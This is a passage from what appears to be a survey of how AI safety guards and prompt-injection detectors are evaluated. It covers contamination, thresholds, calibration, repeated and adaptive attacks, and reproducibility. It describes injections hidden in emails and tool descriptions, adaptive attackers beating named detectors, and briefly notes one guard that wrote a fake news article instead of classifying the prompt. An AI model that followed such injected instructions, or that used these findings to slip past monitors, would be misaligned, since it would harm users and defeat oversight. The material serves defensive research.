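| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points | 53 to 62 points |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 points | 22 to 31 points |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 points | 0 to 9 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 points | −6 to 3 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points | −4 to 5 points |

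The mix of harmful and benign prompts explains essentially all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy gap between the two sets. It caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both, but it passes nearly all benign prompts, which made up a larger share of the public set. Qwen3Guard's gap remains after accounting for this mix, because its accuracy was high on both harmful and benign public prompts.

Contamination is only one possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's result, because the new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many public prompts are open requests for something harmful, such as a phishing email. The new ones often include a professional reason, such as a thesis on ransomware or a test of a company's security. A guard trained on neither set might do much worse on the new prompts, as the earlier comparison of development and held-out difficulty showed.

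Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt is "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" and another is a question about the symptoms of common poisons for a toxicology exam. Young's error rates count such boundary cases as harmful prompts that the guards wrongly allowed, but a developer could reasonably want a guard to allow both. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that the guards' developers would label the prompts the same way.

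A cleaner test would add new prompts in the same direct style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard's accuracy also fell sharply on those, contamination or overfitting would be a more likely cause. If it fell only on prompts with a professional framing, the framing would be the more likely cause.

Young also ran five of the guards with seven different sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which Young takes as evidence that it understands harm instead of matching patterns. But the test prompts were the same each time, so a guard that had memorised them could be just as stable. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, which shows how much an outside tester's choice of instructions can affect a guard's score.

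The study recommends choosing guards mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as a possible choice where new attacks are likely. That guard had the smallest generalisation gap, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts and flagged about a third of the benign ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and one of those answers was a complete fake news article.

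All of Young's prompts are single chat messages, so these results don't measure how a guard handles tool outputs or proposed actions. Before publication, Young notified organisations that deploy the guards, but the paper includes no reply from them.

### Using dates to rule out overlap

An outsider who knows when a model's training data ends can sometimes rule out contamination without seeing the data. The training data of Liu's Llama judge ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo appeared, so the judge can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks. It detected 55.3% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. A model can therefore detect some of these attacks without having seen them in training, but the share is uncertain because the judge's confidence interval is wide.

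Outside testers can also choose attacks by publication date. BELLS, a benchmark project from the French research centre CeSIA, tests guards against known jailbreaks and against types published after the guard's release, according to *BELLS*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. This works only if the tester knows which version of the guard is running, because a company can retrain a hosted guard without changing its name. Even a jailbreak published after the guard's release may be a small variation on an old one.

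*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used BELLS to compare commercial and open guards on 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. Specialised guards recognised some known jailbreak patterns, but some of these guards caught almost nothing when the harmful question was asked directly or disguised with an unfamiliar technique. A guard that catches a jailbreak but lets through the same question in plain words has probably learned to recognise the form of the jailbreak rather than the harm in the request.

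According to CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 consistently outperformed the specialised guards in tests from January and February 2025. CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* gives the very simple instructions these models received, which were to output 0 or 1 depending on whether a prompt was benign or harmful. CeSIA left out Meta's Llama models because they failed to answer more than half of the time.

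Some specialised guards may have failed because they were built for a narrower job. A jailbreak detector can be designed to let a plain harmful question through and leave the refusal to the main model. CeSIA asks developers to state what their systems are meant to catch, which would let testers tell these cases apart from real misses.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia) extends the BELLS comparison to 28 systems from 17 providers and measures cost and delay as well as accuracy.

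### Guards on multi-step tool calls

A guard that scores well on chat may be unable to read an agent's records. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 partial records of agents at work. Each record contains the user's request, the available tools and the steps so far, and the guard must judge whether something has gone wrong.

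The team started from a public benchmark of tool use, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Five models attempted its multi-step tasks, and the team kept only runs that were entirely correct. A program then edited them in two stages:

1. It checked whether a given fault could plausibly occur at a given step.
2. It inserted the fault and cut off the record at that point.

A language model sometimes wrote the inserted text, such as a false argument, but fixed code made each edit, so the team knew exactly where each fault was.

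The faults fall into 12 types, with about 90 records each. Some are attacks, such as a tool description containing an instruction to forward the user's email. Others are privacy leaks, such as passing a secret key to a weather tool. Many are ordinary errors, including calls to tools that don't exist and arguments the user never supplied.

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for five models. The middle column averages the published accuracy over the 12 fault types. The paper's own averages for unsafe records differ, apparently because they usually include the benign records.

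| Guard | Question | Correct on unsafe records | Correct on benign records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guard, 8B (specialised) | Safe or unsafe | 3.9% | 98.8% |
| Llama guard, 8B (specialised) | Safe or unsafe | 13.6% | 97.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Safe or unsafe | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Safe or unsafe | 92.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Safe or unsafe | 87.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Broad type of fault, if any | 83.1% | 84.0% |

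The specialised guards passed almost every record, while several general-purpose models flagged almost all of them. The high recall of GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B on the yes-or-no question is therefore weak evidence that they can find faults. When Qwen3-14B had to choose between broad types of fault, it passed 84.0% of benign records, up from 14.5%. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the whole improvement came from the way the team posed the question.

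Chen and colleagues found that models' accuracy on TraceSafe had a correlation of 0.79 with their scores on benchmarks of handling structured data, such as JSON, and almost none with their scores on resistance to jailbreaks. This fits Liu's finding that the form of the input matters, and suggests that a guard's score on harmful chat prompts poorly predicts its performance on tool calls. The correlation doesn't show that improving a guard's reading of JSON alone would make it more accurate, because models that handle structured data well may have other strengths.

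The specialised guards' low scores also depend on what TraceSafe counts as unsafe. Developers built these guards to recognise harmful content, so few people would expect them to flag a missing unit in a tool's description. But even the Llama guard, which caught every record of one fault type, caught fewer than 10% of the records for ten of the other eleven types.

TraceSafe is newer than the guards it tests, so they are unlikely to have trained on its edited records. It will be less useful as a held-out test for later guards, since anyone can now train on it. A detector trained on it could also learn to recognise truncated records instead of faults, because TraceSafe cuts off unsafe records at the fault but leaves benign ones whole.

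### A frozen threshold and misleading confidence

Outsiders also have to choose a threshold. *Confidently Wrong* measures how well a threshold set on one kind of text transfers to others. The study tested three released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and used a general-purpose model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as a fourth. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in deepset's collection of direct injections, then applied the same threshold to jailbreaks, harmless prompts with suspicious words, and two kinds of instruction hidden in BIPIA's emails and tables. One kind inserts scams or misinformation, and the other hijacks the output, for example by making the model answer in code.

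| Detector | Missed direct injections | Missed jailbreaks | Missed hidden scams and misinformation | Missed hidden hijacks | Benign documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

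The detectors did best on jailbreaks, which resemble the prompts their developers built them to catch. All four missed most of the hijacks, but for different reasons. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the hijacks, slightly worse than chance, so no threshold would have helped much. The judge had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged almost no benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hijacks with a modest increase in false alarms.

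The study's main claim is about how confident detectors are when they miss an attack. A detector's score looks like a probability, so a developer might take a score of 0.01 to mean that a text is almost certainly safe. For each detector, the study averaged one minus the score over the attacks that the detector missed. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses for an estimate.

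Most of this follows from the thresholds. To flag 1% of benign prompts, the study had to set them at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021 for the three released detectors. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so the average could not have been lower than 0.972, 0.996 and 0.979. The consistency of this measure across tests is therefore weak evidence of how new attacks affect the detectors.

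Ordinary calibration error can look good even when a detector gives attacks low scores. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 are attacks. Calibration error is the average difference between the mean score and the share of attacks across groups of texts with similar scores, weighted by group size. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on hidden scams and misinformation, this error was 0.062, but on the attacks alone, the average distance between the score and 1 was 0.907.

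Ordinary calibration error is low here mainly because the test has few attacks, 60 against 778 benign documents. A detector that gave every text a score of zero would catch no attacks, yet its error would be 60/838, or 0.072, almost as low as Prompt Guard 2's. Attack-only error, however, can be high even for a well-calibrated detector. A detector that gave every text a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this test but have an attack-only error of 0.928.

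Neither figure measures how many attacks the guard stops. In this test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the attacks despite its low scores because its threshold was even lower. It also flagged 14.5% of the benign documents. The low scores are dangerous when a developer uses the default threshold of 0.5 or treats the score as the probability of an attack.

The study also checked whether the missed injections would work. It gave the documents to two small open models with no other defence, and 41% to 43% of the attacks succeeded. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, 41% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, against 37% to 45% of the caught ones, so the attacks it missed were about as effective as those it caught.

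## Tests with attackers who respond to the guard

A fixed held-out set contains attacks written without knowing how the guard being tested would respond. It can show whether the guard copes with new wording, new tools or a new source, but a real attacker can change the attack after a refusal and try again. If the guard catches 95% of the set, such an attacker only has to find an attack like the 5% it missed.

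Researchers report three different quantities:

- **Recall on fixed new cases** is the share of attacks the guard catches when each is tried once. Newly generated attacks, like those in AgentRedBench, also measure this if the generator doesn't see the guard's responses.
- **Success within k attempts** is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts achieves the attacker's goal. A case here is a user's task paired with an attacker's goal.
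- **Success of a learning attacker** is the same share when the attacker uses each response to choose the next attempt.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts add up in the same way as false alarms across the windows of a long document. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, this gives 40% after 10 attempts and 99.4% after 100.

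Measured results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The table compares the result with the formula and gives figures for two later models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). These tests mainly measure how well the agent's own model resists injections, but the same arithmetic applies to a guard.

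| Model | Success, one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate mainly because p differs between cases. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of the cases and never on the other half. The average p is 5%, but the attacker can't succeed on more than half of the cases, however many attempts they make. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms this pattern for maths problems and jailbreaks. The formula fits each case separately, but the average success rate over cases rises much more slowly because some cases have a very small p.

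Attempts can also depend on one another. A guard made of fixed rules gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But if the attacker learns from earlier attempts, later ones are more likely to succeed.

The ranking of two guards can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose Guard A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in every case, while Guard B always fails in 5% of cases and never fails in the rest. A looks better after one attempt, when attackers have beaten it in 2% of cases and B in 5%. After 100 independent attempts, they have beaten A in 87% of cases and B still in 5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two jailbreak methods, one of which was less successful on the first attempt but ahead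 by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues also estimate the risk from large numbers of attempts without running them all. They assume that p varies between cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If testers have measured success within n attempts, then for a larger number N,

success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α.

A small α means many cases are very hard to break, so success rises slowly with more attempts. Using 100 attempts per case, Feng and colleagues predicted jailbreak success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. As a rough illustration, the two repeated-attempt figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply an α of about 0.25, which would put success within 1,000 attempts at about 79%. The method assumes the attacker draws every attempt the same way, so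 it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

### Attackers who learn from each response

The January 2025 evaluation also measured the effect of attacks developed for a particular model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The testers held out tasks from the attackers rather than attacks from the builders, so the 81% shows that the attack worked beyond the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three simulated applications.

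*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but it rose above 90% for most of the 12. Four of the defences were separate detectors. An automated attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

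That attacker saw each detector's verdict and confidence score. A deployed guard might reveal neither, but anyone can get both from a downloadable guard by running a private copy. Knowing how a defence is designed also helps an attacker. Against one of the other defences, attack success was 76% without this knowledge and 95% with it. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

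A guard's score against adaptive attacks depends partly on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tested PIGuard and other defences that do well on fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time in that study, while Nasr and colleagues found a 71% success rate against PIGuard. The two studies used different attackers and agent models.

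Some checks withstand long attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations by an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in program code, which checked responses before they reached the user, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks all came from one automated attacker, so they were not independent tests. Checking a response for a secret is also a narrower task than deciding whether a user wanted a payment.

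### Many attacks, few techniques

Developers often use an automated attacker to collect successful attacks, then train the agent's model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection gives a stronger defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice cases. With the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

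He and colleagues trained the model on each collection and tested it on 40 AgentDojo cases with three unfamiliar kinds of attack, two of them adaptive. They repeated this with a second model and a second training method, and with a third collection from their own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE. Each percentage below is a worst-case hijack rate, meaning the highest success rate among the three attacks.

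| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

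PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but only one of the differences is large. That difference is between rates of 47.5% and 27.5%, or 19 and 11 hijacked cases out of 40. It is 20 ± 21 points if the samples are treated as independent. The other three comparisons differ by one or two cases, and the two Llama collections are almost the same size. The results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but they are weak evidence that a larger collection makes the defence worse. PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the strongest defences.

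He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. An attack tool that is rewarded for every success can keep earning rewards by repeating the first technique that works. Both tools include checks to encourage variety, but rewording the same attack can satisfy them.

To measure repetition, the team had a language model describe how each attack redirects the agent, ignoring details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to 32 basic techniques, and a second model rated how well the techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, although both tools kept finding additional attacks that succeeded. PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that known techniques explain poorly, reached about 0.60.

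This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The team has not checked the scoring model against human judgment and does not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

The same repetition can inflate a guard's score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out attacks are rewordings of one technique, and the guard catches 99% of them. The other 100 use nine other techniques, and the guard catches 40% of each. Its recall is 93.1% on the whole set but averages only 45.9% per technique, and an attacker can choose any of the nine techniques that the guard misses 60% of the time.

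Builders should therefore count the distinct attack techniques in a test rather than the number of texts, and report recall for each technique. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* likewise advises customers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered.

### Making an adaptive test reportable

An adaptive attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. He and colleagues describe theirs in enough detail to serve as a model:

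| Item to report | Their test |
|---|---|
| Attempt budget | Up to 250 attempts per case for one attacker and 248 for the other |
| Attacker model and version | A named, public variant of Qwen3.5-4B |
| Access to feedback | All the agent's tool calls and their results, and a score for each failed attempt |
| Stopping rule | The first success, or the end of the budget |
| Test of success | AgentDojo's own checking program |
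| Choice of cases | 40 listed cases that fixed attacks had already broken on undefended Qwen3-4B |

The last row means that the hijack rates are not estimates for AgentDojo as a whole. The attackers also had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so the test measured the effect of persistence rather than of knowing the defence. An attacker with a larger model or budget might succeed more often.

If the guard is separate from the agent, the report should state whether the attacker saw only the agent's final behaviour, or also the guard's verdict or score. It should also give the false-positive rate and task completion rate at the same threshold.

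An attack success rate depends as much on its denominator as on the attacker's budget. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

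Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. If the model encountered all 100 in each environment, an average of 1.4 attacks succeeded per environment. The percentage doesn't show whether those successes were spread over every environment or concentrated in very few.

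It is best to decide what each result would mean before running the test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol that specifies the defences, the attacker's knowledge, the measures, and what success or failure would imply. One measure is how often the system asks the user for approval, since a defence can stop attacks by passing every decision to a person.

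Transcripts let others check whether the attacks succeeded, but they can also help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software and only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes.

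### Whether fixed tests still count

Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests with strong adaptive attacks can support a claim that a defence is secure. In their experience, defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. They also hold that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that evaluators can at most try hard to break it and fail. They still see some use for detectors, which are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks.

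When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024, they called fixed sets of injections unsatisfactory and designed it so that researchers could add new attacks. Even so, several of the studies described earlier used only its built-in attacks.

The case for using a fixed set of attacks is that it makes guards easier to compare and costs less. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rely on attack success rates that measured different things. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. With a fixed set, every guard faces the same attacks, which also allows paired comparisons. Builders can use the set for regression testing as well, rerunning old attacks after each change to check that the guard still catches them.

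Adaptive tests require too many agent runs to repeat after every change. He et al. calculate that attacking 420 AgentDojo cases with both of their adaptive attackers could take 209,160 runs for each defence, so they used 40 cases.

Their results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, show what a fixed test can miss. SecOPD, an earlier defence, also trains the agent's model.

| Defence | Five fixed attacks, average success | Stronger adaptive attacker |
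|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 70% |
| SecOPD | 0.5% | 30% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5% |

The columns use different cases, so results can only be compared between rows in the same column. The fixed attacks showed that both defences helped, but not which worked better. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 12 of 40 cases against SecOPD and 2 against PIPETTE.

A poor score on fixed attacks is good reason to reject a guard, since an adaptive attacker can use those attacks too. A good score is evidence that the guard stops the kinds of attack in the set, but showing that it resists determined attackers requires an adaptive test. Developers can report both, as Anthropic does in a system card with separate sections for a fixed benchmark and for adaptive attackers.

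Recurring competitions can keep fixed test sets current. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that added participants' new attacks to an open benchmark and leaderboard. Dziemian and colleagues later assembled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from their own contest. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated that contest several times, most recently in August 2026.

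The choice of target models affects how useful the collected attacks are. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark built mainly from attacks on weak systems would therefore be too easy for a strong guard.

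## Making a safety score reproducible

Suppose a team reports that its guard caught 81% of held-out attacks. Other people can check that score in three ways, and each way tests a different claim:

| Claim | How others check it |
|---|---|
| The same files give the same score | Recompute the score from the saved verdicts and labels |
| A new run of the same design gives a similar score | Run the same guard again, on the same cases or on new ones from the same generator |
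| An independent team reaches the same conclusion | Test the guard on cases that the other team wrote or collected |

Recomputing a score, rerunning the guard and testing it on new attacks are separate checks, and a guard can pass one and fail another. If the team saved every verdict, anyone can recompute the 81% exactly, even if the model behind the guard has since changed and a rerun might give a different score. The guard might also give the same verdicts on the old cases for years and still miss most of the attacks that another team writes.

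The files a team releases determine how far others can check its results. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a rule-based program that screens genome-editing plans proposed by AI agents, and assigns each of its main results to a tier. Anyone can rebuild a tier 1 result from public data and the released code. For a tier 2 result, the release contains intermediate outputs, such as a model's scores, but not the original inputs. A tier 3 result needs data that others must obtain separately, for example under a licence.

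Even a partial release makes some checks possible. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest to attack an email agent. Its release includes the labelled attacks and the outputs of every defence, but only four of the defences in full. Other researchers can verify the reported analysis, though they can't rebuild every defence.

### Fixing the data, the split and the software

A dataset's contents can change under the same name, because the publisher can correct labels or add cases at any time. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Red Hat, 2026) shows how this can affect a guard test. EvalHub is an open-source harness that runs a guard on public datasets with one command. In Red Hat's example, a DeBERTa classifier was 88.9% accurate on a set of injections and jailbreaks, and search patterns were 51.1% accurate.

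The printed configuration names a dataset, its test split and the labels that the guard should block. It doesn't name a revision of the dataset, so the same command could run different cases next year. Naming the revision is a precaution that applies to any public collection of ready-made tests, including the one that comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework.

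A reproducible score also requires fixed software versions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* provides five commands that regenerate its main results in about four minutes. But the commands download the project's current code and install AgentDojo without specifying a version of either, so a later update could change the results.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, fix more of these parts. Their benchmark measures how well language models improve an agent's prompts, tools and control code. The method works equally well for a guard test:

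1. They refer to each dataset by an identifier that always points to the same version.
2. They store a manifest, which is a file listing the cases in each split, alongside the code.
3. The program that creates the splits compares its output with the stored files, byte by byte.
4. A lockfile records the exact version of every software package.
5. When the starting agent changes, a script measures its baseline score again using the original evaluation code.

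The manifest is necessary even if a dataset has official splits, because researchers often depart from them. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tests a guard that relies on banks of reference prompts, which the study took from a dataset's official training split. The test cases came from the other splits, plus training prompts of more than 1,000 tokens that weren't in any bank. The dataset and its official splits are therefore not enough to reconstruct that test set. The banks are also part of the guard, so they need a hash as much as the code does.

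*Gate AI* uses a hash to identify a test collection of 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. A small program called a loader fetches each benchmark and converts it to a common format. The harness hashes the loader files together with the maximum number of samples to take from each benchmark. If either changes, the hash changes, and the harness does not reuse results saved from the old collection.

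This hash covers the instructions for building the collection, not the finished cases. If a loader fetches a benchmark by name and the publisher edits that benchmark, the cases change but the hash stays the same. Hashing the assembled cases as well would detect the change.

The *Gate AI* harness uses a single seed for every random choice in the evaluation, including the splits and the resampling for confidence intervals. It saves intermediate results to files so that later steps can start from them. A separate check runs the evaluation twice with the same seed and requires the detector's probabilities to match byte for byte.

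These measures help the developers reproduce their own score, but outsiders face two obstacles. First, the paper treats the detector as a black box, and the deployed version has additional training on internal data. Second, the paper gives two accounts of how the developers chose the headline threshold. According to one passage, they used the predictions they then scored, and according to another, they used separate validation data. If the first account is right, the reported false-positive rate of 1.0% means less, because the developers would have picked the threshold to keep that rate at or below 1%.

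### What a seed does and does not fix

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues list each part of their evaluation with its seed and say whether it gives the same result every time. This is a shortened version:

| Component | Seed | Same result every time? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule-based screen | None, as it uses no random numbers | Yes |
| 46 single-call attacks | None, as the program tries every combination from fixed lists | Yes |
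| 180 multi-call attacks and 180 benign sessions | 1234 | Yes, if the number of sessions and the order of categories stay the same |
| Language-model judges | 1234 for the scoring program, with most judges' answers at temperature zero | The scoring does, but the models' answers may not |

The condition on the multi-call sessions arises because a single random number generator produces all of them in sequence. If someone raises the number of sessions per category from 60 to 61, the extra sessions use random numbers that would have gone to the next category, and every later session changes. Testers can avoid this by giving each case its own seed, computed from its family's name and its case number. Adding a case then leaves the others unchanged.

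The function that computes these seeds must always give the same value for the same text. Python's built-in hash function gives different values each time the program starts, unless the user fixes a separate setting called the hash seed. *TabOmics* (2026) describes a model for biological data whose developers recorded their random seeds but didn't fix the hash seed in most of the original training runs, so nobody can regenerate the exact synthetic data from those runs. A standard function such as SHA-256 avoids this problem.

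A single seed can also give an unusually good result. With seed 1234, BioFirewall raised no false alarms on 60 benign sessions in one category. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues then tried 20 seeds, and with 12 of them BioFirewall flagged one session in 60. Across all 20 seeds, that is 12 false alarms in 1,200 sessions, or 1%.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. At that setting it always picks the most probable next token, but the computed probabilities can change slightly between runs.

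The change starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. A language model keeps more digits but performs very many additions, and their order can affect the last few digits of the result.

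A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following work published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, explains that low-level GPU programs may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, even if each program is repeatable for a given batch size. The user doesn't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities. Setting a seed doesn't help, because it controls random sampling and not the order of additions.

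Small changes matter most when two answers are almost tied. A judge that gives "safe" a probability of 50.1% and "unsafe" 49.9% may reverse its verdict on the next run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, models and batch sizes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. If a judge reasons in text before giving its verdict, one different word early on can also change the rest of its argument.

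Sending requests one at a time removes the effect of other users but not all variation. Servers often store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that this changes how much of the prompt the model processes in one step, which can also change the rounding. Such reuse is likely with an LLM judge, because every case begins with the same instructions. The paper cites another study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

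Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs that keep the same order of additions whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the programs gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this overhead may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

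A guard test is a form of verification, so the extra overhead of a deterministic run may be acceptable. But such a run shows only one of the verdicts a borderline case might receive in ordinary use. If the deployed guard will run without the deterministic setting, testers also need several ordinary runs to measure how much the score varies.

Ursekar and colleagues measure how much a score moves between runs. They score the same agent twice on the same cases and use the typical difference to set a "resolution band" for each task. They treat any smaller difference between two agents as unresolved. On their four tasks, the bands correspond to about 3 to 4 points of the underlying score, even though each score averages three attempts per case. A guard's builders could calculate a similar band before claiming that a new version is 2 points better.

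### Hosted models that change

A company that hosts a model can replace or withdraw it. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues asked several hosted models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. In a test recorded in June 2026, DeepSeek-v4-flash caught none of the hazardous examples. In July, the model with the same name caught 78% of the hazardous examples it judged.

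The researchers attribute the change to different model versions. Only the summary figure survives from the June test, so others can't check whether the prompt or the way of reading the answers also changed. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, was no longer available for the later test.

Testers can save every prompt and raw response, along with the date and the model version reported by the provider. Anyone can then recompute the old score and check whether the harness read each answer correctly, although saved responses can't show how the current model would behave. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues kept only the final verdicts or summary counts from the two original experiments, and they note that this makes it impossible to check how the harness read the answers. Their released harness now saves every response.

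The model's name is even less reliable when a request goes through a gateway, a service that resells access to other companies' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) audited ten commercial gateways and found cases where the gateway supplied a lesser model than the one requested. A tester who wants to report the model's version should therefore use the provider's own service or run an open model locally.

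### When the guard gives no answer

A guard may time out, refuse to judge a text, or return output the harness can't read. The harness then has to count the case as flagged, count it as passed, or leave it out. In the study by Quincozes and colleagues, for example, the LLM-only guard let the original text through whenever it failed.

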